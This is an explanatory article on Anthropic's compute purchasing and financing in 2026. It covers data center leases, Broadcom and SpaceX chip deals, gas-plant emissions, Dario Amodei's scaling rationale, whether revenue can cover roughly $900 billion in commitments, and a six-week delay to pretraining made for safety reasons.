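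Vaughan, in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, writes that Anthropic is pressing its partners to finish data centers sooner because every server it plugs in early "could be wildly profitable". Drawing on Vaughan's article, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the gain at $1.3 billion for each month saved. He also reports that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and that planned growth should bring the total to 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 by 2027 and more than 15 by 2028.

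Anthropic Direct is meant to reduce Anthropic's dependence on its competitors, but has so far done so only partly. Anthropic gets buildings designed for its own work, and it can choose the chips later. But Google backs the rent at the five Fluidstack sites and at Hubbard, and all six will use Google's TPUs. If Fluidstack defaulted at Lake Mariner, Google could become the tenant.

The cost savings are also unproven. Anthropic expects "long-term economic advantages", according to Forlini, but it has published no comparison with cloud prices. By leasing directly, Anthropic should avoid paying a cloud company's profit margin, but it takes on problems that a cloud company would otherwise handle, such as a building that is ready before its chips are.

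Delay is probably the larger risk in the next few years. The $213.8 billion of commitments that aren't yet firm includes arrangements in which another company must first obtain financing, facilities or approvals. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows that only $4.3 billion of this falls in the period to 30 September 2027. If some of those projects fail, Anthropic won't owe the money for them, but it will lack the capacity they were meant to provide.

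### Broadcom's chip lease and notes

Broadcom helps Anthropic pay for TPUs in two ways. First, it acts as guarantor. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction, has arranged to borrow $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. It leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay its lenders. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive, so they never have much more at stake than the equipment already delivered.

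Broadcom backs $30 billion of that debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and must then pay those lenders what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and would be repaid last.

The interest rates give a rough idea of what Broadcom's backstop is worth. The largest protected portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent, and the unprotected portion pays 8.5 percent. Epoch points out that the gap of 2.75 percentage points also reflects the order of repayment, so it is an upper limit on the backstop's value, equal to $660 million a year on $24 billion.

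In the second arrangement, Broadcom is the lender. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes rent each quarter. Under an agreement effective 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are formal promises to pay later, in place of that rent. Rijo reports that Anthropic can't draw any of the $42 billion as cash.

The notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest. Anthropic doesn't pay this interest as it falls due. Each quarter a quarter of the annual rate, 2.25 percent, goes onto the principal, and the next quarter's interest applies to the larger sum. Over five years, or 20 quarters, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow like this:

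$1 billion × 1.0225²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

The five years are an illustration, not the term of the notes. A note that Anthropic issues during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carries 13 percent interest, and at that rate $1 billion would grow to about $1.90 billion over those five years.

Anthropic benefits because it can use the chips and collect revenue from them before paying the rent in cash. The 9 percent rate is expensive, though, and higher than the 8.5 percent that investors accepted on the riskiest part of the AI XPV debt. Broadcom is also taking a large risk, because it would be left holding the unpaid notes if Anthropic failed.

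### Gas plants and local objections

Data centers need power sooner than many grids can supply it, so some of Anthropic's developers are building gas plants on site. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the Better Data Center Project, a group critical of the industry's use of gas, estimates that on-site gas will supply about 2.5 gigawatts, or 25 percent of the power at Anthropic's identified sites. About 80 percent of that would come from simple turbines and engines, which pollute more per unit of electricity than modern combined-cycle plants. The group found no direct Anthropic commitment to renewable power in the United States but did find some in Norway and Canada.

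Its main estimate is that power for these sites will cause 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions in 2028, with a range of 17 to 38 million. By comparison, California's power plants emitted 31.1 million tons in 2024. The estimate assumes that gas and coal plants will meet nearly all the extra demand on the grid and that the sites will open on time. The first assumption is reasonable in the short run, but it means Anthropic gets no credit for wind and solar farms already operating. At the group's own figures for emissions per unit of electricity, 32 million tons implies an average draw of about 7.7 gigawatts, so emissions would be lower if the sites opened late.

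The gas plants also commit Anthropic to long-term payments. Some of its power and data center contracts run for 20 years with annual price increases, while its chip leases from Broadcom run for five. Anthropic has to pay for the contracted capacity even if it doesn't use it, and it bears fuel costs with no cap. These terms let developers finance the plants but expose Anthropic to gas prices through several generations of chips. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center provider's power contract.

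People who live near the sites also have reasons to object. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* reports that 71 percent of US adults in a March 2026 Gallup survey opposed building AI data centers in their area. It also cites a Pew finding that 54 percent thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January. The surveys weren't about Anthropic, but its developers need permits from the same public. Jobs are a weak counterargument, since a $50 billion plan that creates 800 permanent positions creates one for every $62.5 million.

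Anthropic's reply is mostly about electricity bills. It has publicly promised to cover price increases that its data centers cause for consumers, including the cost of the grid equipment needed to supply the centers. This addresses a real complaint, because households could otherwise end up paying for power lines that serve a data center. The promise will be hard to apply because electricity prices rise for many reasons, and someone has to decide how much of an increase Anthropic caused. It also offers little to people living beside a gas plant, who may object mainly to the air pollution or noise.

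## Amodei on scaling, and whether Anthropic can pay for what it ordered

Anthropic has signed power and building contracts of up to 20 years because Dario Amodei expects models to keep improving as developers train them with more compute. He formed that view several years before co-founding the company.

### Why Amodei wants more compute

In 2017 Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he summarized for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. He argued that clever new techniques matter little compared with seven basic ingredients. Four are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that a model can keep getting better at, such as predicting the next word of a text. The other two are mathematical techniques that keep the calculations stable.

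Early language models fit this view. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web, and it gained abilities that nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, though not very well.

By 2026 Amodei had extended the argument to reinforcement learning. He said scores on math contests rise log-linearly with training time, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern across many other tasks. Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount to the score. If going from 1 unit of training to 10 adds five points, going from 10 to 100 adds about five more. The gains are predictable, but each one takes about ten times as much training as the last, which helps explain why Anthropic's orders have grown so quickly.

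Patel objected that nobody has published a general scaling law for reinforcement learning. He also raised a doubt he associated with the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that a system that really learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of custom training tasks to use Excel. Amodei replied that Anthropic wants the tasks to be varied enough for the model to generalize, as GPT-2 did, and isn't trying to cover every skill. He conceded that models need trillions of words of text while people need far fewer, and called this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He may be right for a company buying compute, because an inefficient method still works if the company can afford enough compute.

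Amodei gave a 90 percent chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, an interviewer asked whether AI with general human-level ability would require another breakthrough as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. "I think scaling is going to get us there," he answered, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*.

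His forecasts are less exact about timing. He told Patel that progress had matched his expectations, "plus or minus a year or two". That's a good record for a technology forecast, but a company that orders compute years ahead can go bankrupt if its forecast is off by a year.

### How much to order

Like Rao, Amodei sees a danger of buying too much or too little compute when ordering it one to two years ahead. He called this a "real dilemma" at DealBook, in remarks covered by Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

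Amodei gave Patel an extreme example, which Fortune (2026) also reported. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at around $10 billion a year in early 2026. Two more years of that growth would take it to $1 trillion. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". If the growth came a year late, revenue would be about $100 billion, $900 billion less than the cost of the compute.

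The example assumes that Anthropic would spend all its expected revenue on compute. A company that planned to spend half could survive a much larger revenue shortfall, which is why Amodei said his margins determine how much room for error he has. The rule he gave at DealBook was to buy an amount that Anthropic could afford even in a "10th percentile scenario", meaning a level of revenue it expects to exceed nine times out of ten.

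Amodei could be right about scaling and still order too much computing capacity, because revenue may arrive later than expected even if the models improve. He distinguishes the models' rapid improvement from their spread through the economy, which is also fast but comes later. A large company has to get even a very capable tool through its legal, security and compliance reviews.

### The shortage of 2026

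Anthropic erred in the other direction, by underestimating its growth. In December 2025, Amodei didn't know whether the company's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the following year. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue was running at $67.8 billion a year. If $20 billion was close to his cautious case, Anthropic had planned to be financially safe with less than a third of the annual sales rate it reached.

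By the end of March, demand had exceeded the supply of available chips, and customers ran into usage limits. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a company in that position can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute. Anthropic limited usage and then rented Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, which owns the rival AI developer xAI.

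In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. By June its agreements with SpaceX covered about 325,000 GPUs at two sites for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion in all. In late September, 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光* relayed a Reuters report that put the maximum at $84.5 billion. In its October prospectus Anthropic gave a maximum of $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

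Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, but only after an initial period. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that the first agreement could end in early April 2027 at the earliest, and the second at the end of May. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the short term was SpaceX's request. The clause protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX take back the chips, which it has a use for. In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX described training its Grok 5 model at one of the two sites.

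Anthropic said that the $5.0 billion of short-term compute it bought in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under long contracts, but didn't say how much more. Even if it paid double, the premium was $2.5 billion. Anthropic also lost any sales that its usage limits prevented, which nobody outside the company can count. The shortage suggests that Amodei's range of forecasts was too narrow, but it doesn't refute his rule, because an expensive quarter is much easier to survive than a bill several times larger than revenue.

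### What the $900.9 billion includes

The $900.9 billion total includes the minimum payments to the three big clouds, chip leases, data center leases that haven't started yet, and deals that are conditional or that a party can still terminate. It leaves out the TPU capacity that Google and other providers are due to deliver from 2028.

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes, and nearly all of the remaining $449.3 billion between 2031 and 2045.

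Earlier totals were smaller partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because they counted different things.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | $517 billion | A press tally of capacity secured in eleven months |
| Late September | At least $518 billion | Ten years of infrastructure spending, from a confidential draft prospectus |
| 21 October | Up to $750 billion | A later account of the draft, including up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
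| 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus $125–150 billion of later capacity |
| 27 October | $630 billion | Seven large service and equipment contracts |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | All signed purchase commitments and leases |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same measure, updated |

Parekh broke down the draft's $750 billion, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up the seven contracts. Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of them by value. The range of $542 billion to $567 billion comes from Forlini, who describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025. That is more likely an accounting date, because Anthropic signed its largest known contracts between March and October 2026.

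Kahn counted $389.9 billion pledged to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. That equals the October prospectus's minimums for the three cloud providers plus SpaceX's maximum of $120.5 billion. The total therefore counts the full SpaceX amount as committed, although Anthropic can cancel most of it.

### Whether revenue can cover the bill

In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute, up from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025. Tully calculates that free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital spending, was about $3.45 billion for the first half of 2026.

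In the third quarter, compute costs rose 77 percent to $9.9 billion while revenue rose 47 percent, so revenue per dollar spent on compute fell to $1.72.

Much larger payments are coming, with $70.7 billion due in the year from 30 September 2026. That is about 1.5 times Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at an annual rate ($46.2 billion), and 1.04 times its third-quarter revenue on the same basis. At the third-quarter rate, sales wouldn't cover the bill even if Anthropic had no other costs, so whether it can pay from sales depends on growth.

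| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Share taken by the $70.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $67.8 billion | 104% |
| Slowing sharply | $81.7 billion | 87% |
| 20% | $109.2 billion | 65% |
| 47%, as in the third quarter | $193.6 billion | 37% |

Cape Fear Advisors calculated the $81.7 billion and $193.6 billion paths. The lower one matches what would happen if growth each quarter were about a third of the previous quarter's rate, as it was when it fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Growth in the next three quarters would then be 15 percent, 5 percent and less than 2 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter and attributed the weak third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models.

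Anthropic also spent about $5.7 billion on costs other than compute in the third quarter, excluding $2.0 billion of non-cash donation charges. That is an annual rate of $22.6 billion. If those costs stayed flat, Anthropic would be about $12 billion short over the year on the slow path.

The shortfall would be larger if Anthropic kept all its SpaceX capacity. When the first-year total was $69.8 billion, Cape Fear Advisors attributed $45.8 billion of it to longer-term suppliers and $4.3 billion to conditional deals. The remaining $19.7 billion would pay SpaceX for little more than six months at the full rate, so the first-year figure probably counts SpaceX only until Anthropic could leave. Staying through September would add roughly $15 billion.

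Anthropic can cover a gap of that size from savings. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. In November it received another $117.6 billion before fees: $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from the seven technology companies. The often-quoted total of $119.5 billion also includes money that went to existing shareholders for shares they sold.

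Anthropic's payments will be harder to meet after September 2027. Another $380.9 billion falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. To keep compute spending at its third-quarter share of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $200 billion a year, three times the third-quarter rate.

If growth followed the slow path and revenue then leveled off at $84 billion a year, Anthropic would have annual compute payments of $117 billion and other costs of $23 billion. It would lose about $56 billion a year, or $180 billion by the end of 2030, which its starting cash of about $228 billion could just about cover. If revenue settled 30 percent lower, perhaps because competition forced down prices, the cash would run out before the end of 2030. These rough estimates assume that Anthropic drops SpaceX and buys nothing beyond its existing commitments, but also that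 every conditional project goes ahead and that nobody lends Anthropic more money.

Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly because its customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver in June, or 15 percent of its compute bill for the year starting in September. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its usage policy, so enforcing that policy would cost it some sales.

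So far, though, customers have mostly bought more. Those already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, according to Rijo, and some 250 customers each spent more than $10 million in the past year. Anthropic is also offering discounts to companies that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which would commit more of its income in advance, as its bills are.

Other AI companies might take capacity that Anthropic no longer needed. SpaceX told regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for its chips because compute was scarce. But Anthropic would most want to shed capacity if demand for AI had fallen generally, and then its competitors would have spare chips too.

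### Suppliers who fund their customer

Some of the money Anthropic spends on chips came from the companies that sell them, including Google. This can make demand look stronger than it is. It also means that if Anthropic failed, Google and Broadcom would lose both a large customer and the money they had invested or lent.

At DealBook, Amodei defended deals in which a supplier pays some of the cost at the start and the AI company pays it back as revenue grows. He saw nothing wrong with them in principle but warned against stacking them until a company needs to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. As Sources understood him, he was indirectly criticizing OpenAI. Given its own commitments, Anthropic now needs about that much revenue to keep its third-quarter ratio of compute to sales. It is in a much stronger position than when he spoke, because it would have to triple its revenue to get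 there, whereas then it would have had to multiply it by about 20.

Most of Anthropic's money comes from sources other than its suppliers and other technology companies, which provided 22 percent of the cash it raised in November. Google's investment in 2026 equals about a quarter of the minimum Anthropic owes it for computing, so the rest will have to come from customers or other investors. The circular deals are therefore a smaller danger than the possibility that customers stop increasing their spending. But the deals would make a downturn worse, because Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

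### Delaying the next model

Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it gave safety too little attention. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he has since admitted that commercial pressure makes it hard for his own company to live up to its aims on safety. The compute contracts add to that pressure, because Anthropic has to keep selling to pay for them.

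On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The prospectus gives the charge some support. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

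Amodei's answer is that the whole industry should slow down. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't do so alone, but on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that it had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), and he said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse.

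At the year's average rate, Anthropic owes about $8 billion for compute over six weeks. It can still use many of the same chips to serve customers, so the capacity needn't be wasted. It is also continuing smaller-scale research, which may be one reason the delay is likely to slow AI progress so little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
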